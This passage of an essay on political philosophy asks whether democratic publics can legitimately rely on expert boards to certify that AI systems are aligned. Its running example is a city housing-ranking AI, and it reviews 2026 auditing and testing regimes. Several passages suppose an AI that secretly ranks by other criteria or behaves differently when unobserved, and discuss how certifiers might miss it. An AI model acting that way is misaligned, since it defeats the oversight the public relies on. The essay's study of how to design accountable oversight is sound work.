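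The board's own job is easier to defend because its purpose is settled. Nobody in the city wants an AI that secretly ranks by something else. Residents also know that a mayor who has bought the system and announced the savings will be tempted to call it safe, especially in an election year, so they could find an independent board's assurance more believable.

The difficult requirement is an objective that people can monitor. If a central bank has to keep inflation at 2 per cent, a voter who knows no economics can compare the target with the published figure. No comparable figure shows whether an AI behaves well when nobody is checking. Banking supervision is a closer comparison. Tucker says that supervisors have insisted they can't publish the condition of a bank, so the legislature has no way to judge their work until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it inconsistent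 with democratic values. Version B looks much like such a regime, because it gives only a verdict and keeps the tests secret.

Tucker's proposal for financial stability suggests a partial remedy. He knows of no objective for managing the ups and downs of credit that could be monitored, so he would have politicians set or approve a standard for how severe a shock the financial system must survive while still providing its main services. The council could set a similar standard for the housing AI. For example, an inspector might visit 200 households each year and rank them by hand, and the council might require that no more than ten differ from the AI's ranking by over 100 places. Anyone could check the result against that limit. This would catch an AI that had begun to rank by the wrong thing in ordinary use, but it might miss one that behaved differently only for households the inspector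 was unlikely to visit.

Tucker's conditions therefore require more than a fair vote. They also require published operating principles and visible disagreement within the board, which version C provides but version B doesn't. But they allow the applicant to ignore the test results, so they are consistent with the central point of the case for delegation.

### Raz's service conception

Equal influence explains why the city may set up a board. It doesn't explain why anyone should defer to the board's verdict instead of judging for herself. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how it could be justified to subject one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities are justified by what they do for the people who obey them. He sets two conditions:

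- The normal justification thesis: a person would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
- The independence condition: on the matter in question, it is better that she comply with those reasons than that she decide for herself.

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates the theory with a yacht club whose directors ban inflatable toys from the marina after weighing the fun against the danger. A member who accepts their authority doesn't add the ban to her own list of pros and cons, because it replaces the considerations the directors were supposed to weigh. If she reopened the question every time, she would lose the benefit of having directors who are better placed to judge it.

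The housing board could provide the same kind of service. The applicant has reason to accept a ranking that reflects need and to resist one that doesn't. If she judges the AI herself, she will probably do little better than guess, while a competent board might tell good systems from bad ones. The independence condition also seems easy to meet. It may matter that people choose their own religion or career even if they choose badly, but hardly anyone's autonomy depends on personally reading a safety argument.

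Unlike an appeal to knowledge, this answers Estlund's question about what makes the expert boss. The board would have authority only where deferring to it helps the residents. It would have no authority over how the city should define need unless it was better at that too.

But Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority meets the two conditions. Otherwise their belief in it is "haphazard", and they would obey a bad authority as readily as a good one. (Viehoff makes the related demand that obeying an expert shouldn't leave people with much the same problem they started with.) So the applicant must be able to find out that the board is reliable, though she needn't know why it is.

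She could find out from the board's record, if it let her compare following the board with trusting or distrusting every system. Suppose the board has judged 40 systems, of which 34 were sound and six were unsound. It rejected five of the unsound systems and wrongly rejected two of the sound ones, so it was right 37 times. Someone who trusted every system would have been right 34 times, and someone who distrusted every system, six times. Following the board therefore worked better than either policy. It was right only three more times than blind trust, but someone following it would have accepted one unsound system instead of six.

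The applicant can use such a record only if somebody other than the board finds out which systems were sound, the new system resembles the old ones closely enough for past success to be informative, and undetected failures are rare. If nobody discovers the bad system that the board approved, it counts as another correct verdict, and the record shows 38 successes instead of 37. A central bank's record is much more reliable in this respect, because people notice inflation when they buy food.

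Placani doubts that anyone can meet Raz's demand for knowledge. If following the board would help the applicant comply with her reasons, she has reason to act *as if* it were a legitimate authority, but Placani argues that this doesn't give her reason to believe that it is one. People may also be unable to weigh better compliance against the value of deciding for themselves, and what "right reason" requires can be too vague for anyone to tell whether an authority has improved compliance with it.

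The problem of acceptance without belief seems manageable for the city, which mainly needs residents to act on the board's verdict. Vagueness is a more serious problem, because if residents can't agree on whether a crowded family is needier than someone who has waited ten years, no record can show that the board has helped them do what need requires. The board can have a meaningful record only if the council has first said what counts as a correct ranking, which is a reason for a clear mandate separate from Tucker's.

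### Estlund's coin flip

Suppose the city relies on fairness alone, without claiming that the board is good at its job. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that fairness can't be enough. If a vote mattered morally only because it treats everyone fairly, the country could settle the list of candidates much as it does now and replace the final vote with a coin toss. The toss would be fair, since everyone would have the same zero chance of changing the outcome. It would also save the money spent on campaigns and the time spent on public debates. Hardly anyone thinks it would justify laws as well as an election does, so fairness can't be the whole explanation. Estlund suggests that people want the procedure to take account of citizens' views because they expect those views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

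The objection is even stronger when applied to certification. The city could decide whether to certify each AI system by tossing a coin, or by letting five randomly chosen voters guess. Both methods would be fair, but neither would give the applicant any reason to accept a ranking.

A defender might reply that what matters is equal *influence*, which a coin toss gives nobody. This is a good answer about elections, because citizens may reasonably want to rule themselves together, and a coin toss takes that away from all of them equally. But it doesn't help with the board, because the residents' equal influence ends when the council appoints it. If the council then let the members decide by tossing coins, the residents would have authorised the procedure democratically, but the certificates would still give no assurance about the AI.

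The better reply is to concede the point and require that the procedure be fair and also catch misaligned systems more often than chance would. This is close to Estlund's own view of juries and elections. He also explains how such a procedure could create duties for people who never agreed to it. He thinks it would be wrong to refuse consent to a decent jury system proposed in a place that had no criminal courts, and that a person can't escape a duty by refusing wrongly. He calls this normative consent. Cerovac extends it to technical experts, arguing that citizens have duties to one another that they can best fulfill by following expert advice.

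The housing case seems to fit. A resident who rejected every possible certifier would leave families in worse need than herself subject to an unchecked system, and that might well be wrong. But on Estlund's account, refusing is wrong only if everyone qualified to object can see that the procedure tends to get things right. Juries have rules of evidence, cross-examination and a long history. Cerovac's examples of recognisable experts come from established fields such as medicine and engineering. Alignment certification is much newer, and its methods are still changing. So delegation is binding only if the city offers some visible sign that the certifiers are competent, however fairly it appoints them.

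### Authorising what one doesn't understand

A different objection grants that the board may be fair and accurate. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that writes legislation from data about what the whole population wants. Everyone agrees that its policies are better than the politicians' were, and eventually the citizens vote in a referendum to adopt whatever it proposes. Slater thinks such a society would lack something even if it never passed a bad law, because its people would no longer authorise what happens to them.

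He compares this to an assistant who orders new furniture without being asked. The employer may feel wronged even if she would have placed the same order the next day. For Slater, the value at stake is autonomy. Following the philosopher Ben Colburn, he understands this as deciding what is valuable and being responsible for living accordingly. He thinks a political community can be autonomous in roughly this sense, but only if its authorisation is regular and informed. A vote every fifty years isn't self-government, and people can't properly take responsibility for decisions they know nothing about.

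If Slater is right, the residents' vote for the certifying board might give it little legitimacy. They may understand "the board will check that the AI is aligned" about as well as a contract in a foreign language. Stone and Mittelstadt raise the same difficulty for theories that base legitimacy on consent. People can't consent to a system they don't know about, and even with better explanations, some will be unable or unwilling to understand how it works.

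Defenders of delegation can answer that residents authorise the board's mandate, not the contents of its files. A patient can authorise an operation without knowing how to perform it, as long as she knows what the surgeon will try to do, what could go wrong and whether she can still change her mind. Slater allows that in some contexts it may be enough for the public to indicate a general direction. He also doesn't require an explanation that every citizen can follow, because those who understand it can explain it to the rest.

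This reply is convincing about technique but less so about risk. A patient who doesn't know how often an operation kills people hasn't given informed consent, however well she understands its purpose. Similarly, residents need some idea of how often certification fails, and this is one of the things specialists disagree about. The board could still inform them honestly by saying that it doesn't know, or by publishing the range of its members' estimates. It would mislead them by presenting a disputed judgement as a routine inspection.

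Authorisation also has to include a usable power to withdraw it. Suppose the council must renew the board's mandate every four years. If misaligned systems produce no visible signs and the board publishes only its approvals, residents will know no more at each renewal than they did at the last. They would have a formal right to revoke the delegation but no way of telling when to use it. To use that right, they need information about failures, which could come from outside inspections, published dissents or staff who are free to report problems.

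*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri 2024) proposes that the public authorise the principles AI models are trained to follow, rather than only a board. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, trains its models to follow a written list of principles it calls a constitution. Under Abiri's proposal, citizens would help draft such a document through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and the law would require developers to use it in training every leading model in the country. This would give people a say over the ends AI systems are supposed to serve, in words they can read and argue about.

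It would be an attractive way to write a mandate, but Abiri assumes for the sake of argument that training on a constitution works as its developers say, which is much of what certifiers would have to establish. A city could hold an exemplary assembly on what "need" means, and the AI could still learn a different meaning.

### Auditors and testers in late 2026

No existing body does the job of the imaginary housing board. The auditors, testing programmes and institutes of late 2026 examine AI models for safety, for example by testing whether they can break into computer networks, but don't certify any AI for governing. A government that wanted certifiers would probably start with these bodies, so they are still worth comparing with the conditions above.

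On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

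The first deadlines were set on 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord has no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gave 31 January as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls.

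This is a weak form of delegation by Tucker's conditions. No legislature defined the auditors' objective, and the companies are due to hire them before the minimum standards for internal controls exist. The companies also choose their own auditors, which is like letting the AI's vendor pick the board in the housing city. The accord does not solve the problem of commitment either. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", and a company can abandon a nonbinding promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the commitments into binding regulation, which could fix some of these problems.

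The auditors' competence is a separate worry. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Both Raz's test and the amended reply to the coin flip require certifiers to do better than the alternatives, and their past record is weaker evidence of this if the systems keep changing.

The US government also has its own testing framework. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that an executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information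 about the framework. Because an elected president is responsible for it, the framework has a stronger democratic basis than auditors whom companies hire. But outsiders can't monitor an objective they haven't seen, and this is the kind of "trust us" regime Tucker criticises in banking.

Congress could provide a proper mandate. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to certification, because it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it might leave the regulator without the clear objective Tucker wants. A draft called the SAFE AI Act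 would place government evaluators inside the companies. If any of these became law, Congress could later amend or repeal it. But a regulator inside a government department might have little protection from the president, which would make it more accountable to an elected official but less independent.

California already has a statute on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) examines the choices the state faces in implementing it and expects them to matter well beyond California. The statute meets at least the condition that an elected assembly made the rules and can change them.

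The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, is closer to the adviser that Tucker thinks expertise can justify. It publishes findings that others can use in their own decisions and is fairly open about their limits. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start of a hacking test. A resident doesn't need to understand the test to see the value of that disclosure. But if the housing city hired the same testers, the council would still have to tell them what ranking by need means and how many mistakes it would tolerate.

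## The middle view: citizens judge the certifiers, not the evidence

Residents who leave the checking to certifiers need some sign that the certifiers are competent, and few could find it in the test results. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that they can find it by examining the experts instead. Good policy often depends on research that most citizens can't assess, but Anderson denies that this forces a choice between irresponsible policy and undemocratic policy. People rely on others for most of what they know, and she thinks technical policy stays democratically legitimate if citizens can reliably judge which experts to believe and whether those experts agree.

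Second-order assessment is therefore enough for the housing applicant, who needn't understand the tests. But a fair procedure for appointing the board doesn't meet Anderson's standard if the applicant still can't tell whether the members are any good.

### Anderson's criteria

Anderson doesn't expect citizens to work hard at this. She assumes they have a secondary-school education and basic Web skills, and she counts information as readily accessible only if it appears in the first few results of a simple search or in prominent links from them.

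She asks whether experts are in a position to know, whether they are honest, and whether they respond to evidence and argument. For expertise she gives a ladder with eight rungs:

1. Lay people.
2. People with a science degree, or a professional degree in a distant applied science.
3. Scientists with doctorates in other fields.
4. Scientists from other fields with a relevant skill, such as a statistician checking someone's statistics.
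5. Scientists with doctorates in the field.
6. Scientists who regularly publish research in it.
7. Scientists whose findings other experts build on.
8. Leaders of the field, who may have won its major prizes or developed its standard methods.

An expert's word deserves more weight the higher she stands, and the weight rises steeply over the last three rungs.

Four things count against an expert's honesty: a conflict of interest, such as money from someone with a stake in the answer; past scientific fraud; misleading statements, such as cherry-picked data; and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

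Anderson's third criterion, epistemic responsibility, is whether experts answer to other inquirers. She distrusts people who avoid peer review, hide their data or methods "for no good reason", promote theories that the public knows to be baseless, or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. Suppose someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, and a palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales. If the person who rejects evolution just repeats the claim, a listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the palaeontologist hasn't been answered.

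Citizens can check whether trustworthy experts agree by looking at reviews of the research literature, surveys of experts, and statements by bodies such as national academies. Anderson advises them to suspend judgement until there is a consensus and then to accept it, even if a handful of scientists dissent.

### Her test case, and the gap she found

In April 2010 Anderson applied the criteria to global warming. The first permanent search result was Wikipedia's article, which led her to others on scientific opinion and the public controversy. The articles reported a survey of peer-reviewed papers in which 75 per cent endorsed or assumed human-caused climate change, 25 per cent took no position, and none rejected it. In a survey of climatologists who actively published on climate change, 97 per cent agreed that human activity contributes significantly to it.

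A reader could check the dissenters just as easily. The Oregon Petition against the theory claimed 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher. Anderson also compared how the two sides handled mistakes. When critics attacked a reconstruction of past temperatures, the National Academy of Sciences investigated, found some errors and confirmed the main result. One of the original scientists corrected the errors and published new work based on better data, while the critics kept alleging fraud.

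So the second-order question was easy, but many Americans got it wrong. In Gallup's polls, the share who believed that most scientists thought warming was happening fell from 65 per cent in 2006 to 50 per cent in 2010, while the share who thought the news exaggerated its seriousness rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

Anderson suggests three causes. The first is that journalists "balanced" scientists with unqualified critics. Nearly 60 per cent of climate articles in two leading American newspapers suggested uncertainty about whether warming existed or what caused it, against 9 per cent in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. The second is that Americans increasingly lived among people who shared their politics and read websites with the same political slant. The third is that people tended to trust experts whose conclusions suited their values, which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues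 call cultural cognition. Kahan's team showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author called warming a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as a trustworthy expert, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When he called it a low risk, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent respectively.

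Anderson concludes that people can judge experts but often aren't inclined to. She hopes that more discussion between people who disagree, more varied spokespeople for science, and better reporting would help, though she admits these remedies are speculative.

Legitimacy might require only that citizens be able to judge the certifiers, or it might require that they actually do so. If the ability is enough, the city in the housing example does its part by publishing what residents need, even if most of them ignore or misread it. That seems right as far as fairness to the applicant goes, but a bad board won't be exposed if no one uses that ability. Perhaps it's enough if a few residents use it and can make the others listen, as long as the others don't choose whom to listen to by political party.

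### When experts disagree

Global warming was a convenient test because nearly all the qualified people agreed. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who has to choose between two apparent experts with contradictory views. The applicant is in that position if the board votes four to one. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

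Most of the premises in a technical argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a novice can't tell whether they are true. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, and infer that the first knows more. This inference is risky because a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than he is.

Counting the experts on each side is tempting too, but they may be copying one another. Credentials have a similar weakness, since established experts award them to people who share their methods and basic beliefs. Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second opinion adds anything. Suppose a certifier approves 90 per cent of aligned systems and 20 per cent of misaligned ones. Her approval is then 4.5 times as likely if the system is aligned as if it isn't. When a colleague approves it as well, the applicant should multiply 4.5 by another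 ratio:

(chance that he approves what she approves, if the system is aligned) ÷ (the same chance, if it is misaligned)

If the second certifier judges independently and is as accurate as the first, this ratio is also 4.5, and the product is about 20. An applicant who initially thought alignment was 50 per cent likely should then be about 82 per cent confident after one approval and 95 per cent confident after two. If the second certifier signs whatever the first signs, the ratio is 1 and the applicant should stay at 82 per cent. The same is true if the second follows the first only 80 per cent of the time, as long as he is no more likely to do so when the first is right. So four votes for certification might provide little more evidence than one.

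Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that a follower may have chosen her leader carefully, which would make her choice some evidence that the leader is reliable. Even so, the applicant would learn more from four members who had examined the tests separately.

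A novice can often find evidence of bias more easily. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating findings to attract funding, is much harder to detect.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today can become easy to check later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such things right must have some special knowledge. But novices can seldom get these records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's past performance.

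### Applying the criteria to AI certifiers

Version B gives the applicant only the verdict. If the city names the five members, she can look up their degrees and employers, but she has little else to judge them by. Version C adds the dissents, conflicts of interest and past record, but even with these, some of Anderson's criteria work less well for people who evaluate AI than for climatologists.

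The applicant can use her ladder of expertise up to a point, by finding out whether a member has a doctorate in machine learning or publishes research. But the top rungs depend on whose findings other experts rely on and which theories have won acceptance, and a young field has had little time to settle that. A celebrated designer of AI models may also know little about testing them for hidden misconduct, which would put him on the fourth rung rather than the eighth.

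Who employs and pays the members is relevant to whether they are honest. A member who works for the vendor has an obvious conflict of interest, and so do auditors whom AI companies choose and pay, as under the White House accord. Version C would reveal these conflicts. But if most people with the necessary skills have worked for AI companies at some point, the criterion counts against most candidates, including the best ones. The applicant would have to make finer distinctions, for example between someone who left the vendor six years ago and someone who hopes for a contract next year. The city could make this easier by paying the members itself, at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on their verdicts.

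What certifiers may publish bears on their responsibility to other inquirers. They can have a good reason for secrecy, since a developer who has seen the test questions can train a system to pass them, or a bad one, such as a contract that lets the vendor block an embarrassing report. The applicant can't tell which from a missing report alone. So version C ought to include the terms on which the board got access to the system and the name of anyone who can stop publication.

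The applicant can use the dissents to apply Anderson's test about repeated claims. Suppose a dissenter writes that the board tested the AI only on households with complete files, and that the AI may treat other households differently. If the majority replies that the AI passed all its tests, it hasn't answered the objection. If it replies that the board later tested the AI on 300 incomplete files and found the same pattern, it has at least addressed the objection. The applicant can see this difference even if she can't judge whether 300 files were enough.

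The board's record is harder to use, since undetected failures would count as successes. But the board could publish predictions that residents will be able to check, such as how many refusals the appeal tribunal will overturn next year. Repeated failure would be a strong reason to doubt that the board can predict what the AI does when nobody is checking, though success would be only weak evidence that it can.

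The remaining test is consensus, but whether specialists agree on how to certify alignment is itself a technical question. If they don't agree, Anderson advises suspending judgement. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, gives the same advice about vaccinating children aged 12 to 15 against COVID-19, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended and a British expert committee advised against. Watson denies that the public could settle such a disagreement by asking which body seemed more honest and open. He thinks that if the people best placed to know disagree, everyone else should be uncertain too.

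Suspending judgement doesn't settle what the city should do, since it still has to rank 9,000 households. It could admit the experts disagree and let the council decide whether the risk is worth taking. Anderson holds that scientists have no special expertise in value judgements, so residents would be entitled to argue about that decision. But the city could no longer defend the rankings by saying the experts had found the AI aligned.

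Watson also warns that people can manipulate any sign of trustworthiness. The organisers of the Oregon Petition circulated a report formatted to look like an article in a leading scientific journal, with a fake volume number. A vendor that knew residents would look at conflicts of interest and dissents might find five people with clean records and persuade one of them to object to something minor.

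### Making experts answerable

The applicant can't prevent such tricks by herself. Holst and Molander point out in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise* that a novice who uses Goldman's evidence usually ends up back at trusting a whole community of experts to correct its own members. They therefore ask which institutions would make experts use their knowledge properly, and group the possible mechanisms by what each one acts on.

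Governments can influence experts' behaviour by requiring them to use scientific methods where these exist and to publish their background material. They can also review experts' performance and stop appointing people with bad records or a stake in the matter.

Others put experts' judgements under review by making experts defend their assumptions to their peers, other disciplines, officials and interested groups, and finally the legislature and the public. Holst and Molander think it especially important to make experts state what they don't know, because experts tend to be overconfident.

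The remaining mechanisms concern the conditions in which experts work. People reasoning alone tend to look for arguments that support what they already believe, so Holst and Molander prefer groups to single authors. The members of a group need to think differently from one another, or they may only reinforce each other's mistakes. A housing board with a statistician, a housing lawyer and a researcher who studies models' internals would be better in this respect than one with five engineers who had the same training. Its members would also be less likely to copy one another, which by Goldman's calculation makes their agreement stronger evidence.

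Holst and Molander acknowledge that these mechanisms have limits. A council or public meeting that questions the board knows too little to judge many of its answers. Publicity may also make experts deliberate less well, and some scholars would keep the experts' discussions confidential. The city could reasonably keep the board's meetings private and publish the written dissents afterwards, which would preserve most of what the applicant can use.

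Holst and Molander check whether their proposals are realistic by comparing them with the European Commission's rules for its expert advisers. Those rules already call for excellence as judged by peers, declared interests, records of how officials chose the experts, and a mix of disciplines and viewpoints. That shows such rules are feasible, but they concede that practice may be worse than the rules suggest. The applicant has the same problem. She can read the city's rule on conflicts of interest, but someone with the power to inspect the members' finances has to check whether they obey it.

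### How well people judge experts

Anderson's view also depends on how ordinary people use this kind of information. The most useful recent evidence comes from three American studies by Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*. In one, 208 people rated how relevant 18 attributes were to deciding whether someone is an expert. They rated intelligence, personal experience, moral character and financial incentives among the most relevant, and gave little weight to politics.

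Another study tested what makes people trust an expert. The researchers showed 498 participants short biographies of invented experts on six topics, from skincare to police brutality, and randomly varied seven attributes. The results are close to what Anderson would hope for, because better signs of expertise raised trust much more than poorer ones. Longer research experience raised it by 0.54 standard deviations, a relevant degree by 0.53, and recognition from other experts by 0.41. Anecdotal experience raised it by 0.16, a degree from a famous university by 0.11, and a large public following by 0.09.

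The third study also tested the effect of political agreement. Its 1,776 participants read about the author of a best-selling book on abortion, who had either a medical degree and long research experience or an engineering degree and little experience. Some participants also learned whether the author was for or against abortion rights. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the less qualified author who agreed with them at 5.05 on average, and their trust in the well-qualified author who disagreed with them at 4.01. Agreement had more than twice the effect of expertise, and supporters and opponents of abortion rights were about equally biased. People also thought an author's academic background was more relevant when the author agreed with them. This is a problem for version C, because residents may judge the board's published credentials in the same way.

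Qualifications still mattered when participants knew the author's views, however, and other studies also suggest that people continue to care about expertise. *Who is perceived to be an expert on COVID-19 vaccines* (Jalbert, Harris and Williams, 2025) reports four experiments in which biomedical credentials on a Twitter profile made its owner seem more expert, even to conservative and vaccine-hesitant people. *Do Populists Listen to Expertise* reports experiments with over 7,500 people in five countries. Populists were less willing to accept expert advice, but stronger arguments moved them about as much as they moved other people. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, even Republicans rated panels of experts as more legitimate judges of online content than panels of lay people, though by a smaller margin than Democrats did.

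People may be worse at noticing conflicts of interest. For *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025), Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues ran three small experiments with 105 students, 110 people online and 105 members of the Australian public. Participants read about a scientific claim, then about someone who disputed it. All three groups trusted the original scientist more if the critic lacked relevant expertise. The researchers report that the critic's vested interests also mattered among the students. If other people tend to overlook such interests, publishing a register of them will do less good than Anderson's criteria suggest.

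These experiments dealt with medicine, abortion and similar subjects, so applying them to AI certifiers takes some guesswork. Certification might be more like skincare, where people have few political loyalties to protect. But it could become partisan if one party bought the housing AI and the other promised to scrap it. Political loyalty can also distort judgement on non-political subjects. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found that people sought help from those who shared their politics on tasks unrelated to politics, even when others were more accurate. Self-interest could have a similar effect, since families near the top of the list have reason to like the board's approval and the applicant has reason to doubt it.

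Choosing certifiers may also involve a trade-off. *How the public evaluates various sources of scientific information* (Hubner, Lerner and Shulman, 2026) found that Americans saw academic scientists as more liberal but didn't see industry scientists as political. A city that replaced industry engineers with professors to avoid conflicts of interest might lose the trust of some conservative residents.

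### What would count for or against the view

A direct test would give people version C files from several boards whose accuracy the researchers already knew, and ask which board they would rely on. Some participants would learn that the better board had reached a verdict they disliked. If most people still chose the better board, and did so more often than people who saw only version B, that would strongly support Anderson. If they chose no better than people who saw only version B, or chose the board whose verdict they liked, that would count against her.

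Paying some participants for correct choices would help separate capacity from disposition. If they chose much better when paid, they already had the capacity, and Anderson could reasonably blame their social surroundings for their poor choices without payment. If they still chose badly, her condition for legitimacy would not be met, and publishing more about the certifiers wouldn't save the city's case. Without some test like this, her defenders could blame every failure on disposition, so no survey could count against the view.

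The signs people use to judge certifiers also need testing. Güngör and Jalbert's experiments measured whom people trusted. Those findings are useful if credentials go with accuracy, as they generally do in medicine, but nobody can assume this for a new kind of certifier. If boards with no conflicts of interest and careful replies to dissent missed as many misaligned systems as other boards, residents could apply Anderson's criteria perfectly and still trust the wrong people.

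## Whether public justification can rest on trusted testimony

Anderson would let the applicant accept the board's verdict on trust, as long as she can tell that its members are trustworthy. Many public reason liberals would reply that trust is the wrong kind of reason. In their view, the city has justified its ranking to her only if it could take her through its reasoning without asking her to accept any crucial step on the board's word.

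### The standard view

Quong states this position most clearly. Suppose the only valid justification for some conclusion depends on premises A, B and C. Peter is then justified in believing the conclusion only if he is justified in believing all three. If A rests on an eyewitness account that Peter has no good reason to accept, nobody can justify the conclusion to him, even if it is true.

*The Dark Knowledge Problem* (Donahue 2023) finds throughout the literature the assumption that a public justification must be an argument its audience would accept. On this view, officials must be able in principle to lay out the whole argument, including the reasons of any experts they relied on, though they don't have to recite it. The argument must also be largely free of premises that a listener could accept only because she finds the speaker credible. Larmore and the philosopher Thomas Nagel seem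 to exclude such premises altogether. Others allow them where the experts agree, and some of these also require that citizens agree to defer to the experts and can find out how they reached their consensus. Both exceptions require the experts to agree, so a board that split four to one would have trouble using either.

The standard view explains well what is wrong with certain kinds of persuasion. If an official chooses the site of a public well with a dowsing rod and tells a sceptical resident that sound science supports the choice, she may have good reason to believe him. But he has still cheated her, because she would reject his real grounds. Following the view should also make laws more stable, since people may stop accepting a law if they discover that it rests on grounds they reject.

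### Why officials have to ask for trust

Donahue argues in *Public justification beyond legitimacy* (2022) that this standard is too demanding even for an ideal society. (He had published the argument in 2020 in the article "Public Justification and the Veil of Testimony".) He imagines Transparencia, an island with no history of corruption, whose government emails everyone about each new law. One email announces a ban on drinking from plastic bottles within ten metres of natural water, with a $1,000 fine, and the only justification it gives is that this is a good law. The officials have never lied and are nearly always right, and they have reasons that everyone could accept. Donahue thinks the law is publicly justified, or would be if the email added that computer models show it will improve environmental health, even though citizens would be relying on the government's testimony in both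 cases.

He supports this by considering two kinds of citizen. A busy citizen with a family, a job and a hobby has time to master the case for only some of the laws the state will pass. Even if she would accept the rest given more time, that does not reconcile her to them as she is. An inquisitive citizen goes to a public meeting and asks the officials to justify a law, then to justify their justification, and so on until they run out of time. If they limit how long they spend explaining, she can ask them to justify the limit.

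According to Donahue, officials must explain enough to close the gap between the trust they ask of a listener and the default trust they are entitled to expect from her. Any explanation beyond that is a courtesy. They ask for more trust when she would lose more if they were wrong, and for less when she has more assurance from other sources. Default trust depends on the context and on their past dealings with her.

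A new certifying board would have earned little default trust, and the applicant could lose her chance of a home, so on this account the board owes her much more than Transparencia's email. That seems right, but the account also lets a board with a long clean record explain less and less, which is dangerous for alignment because failures can go unnoticed.

### Who stands behind the claim

If Transparencia's officials were lying, the citizens would have the same reasons to believe them, but the law wouldn't be publicly justified. Donahue therefore requires both that people can see reason to accept the law and that the testimony they rely on has the right kind of backing, even if they can't check that it does. Whether testimony has that backing depends on the network of people through whom the claim reached them.

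He illustrates this with networks of three people. Suppose a resident believes a claim because an official told her, and the official heard it from someone who reads tea leaves. Most public reason liberals would deny that anyone had justified the claim to her. She is better off if the claim comes from a group that speaks only when all its members agree. One of them may read tea leaves, but if another shares her standards, the group won't assert anything that fails those standards.

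Majority voting removes this protection. If the dissenter on the housing board is the only member who judges evidence as the applicant would, the four votes for certification don't give the applicant the kind of reason she needs. Requiring unanimity would solve this, though Donahue notes that unanimous votes are often hard to get.

In another of his networks, someone outside the government shares the resident's standards and speaks up whenever an official says something those standards rule out, so this person's silence counts in favour of what officials say. A tenants' association with its own analyst could do this for the applicant, but only if the analyst had seen the files. In version B, the board publishes only its verdict, so the analyst has not seen them and her silence does not count in favour of the verdict.

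### Dark knowledge

A defender of the standard view could accept much of this. The defender could say that citizens may rely on testimony as long as they would still accept the claim if they learned how everyone in the chain had arrived at it. In his 2023 paper, Donahue argues that even this condition is too strict.

He says that a person has dark knowledge if three things are true:

- She knows something.
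- Her other rational beliefs would undermine that knowledge if she learned how she came by it.
- She could not easily have learned this.

His example is Brianna, who runs a rural bed and breakfast. She learned at school that science requires experiments, so she thinks computer simulations may suggest hypotheses but can't establish facts, especially when the stakes are high. She is wrong but not irrational, because her work gives her no reason to study the question, and if she looked into it, she would find textbooks that seem to support her.

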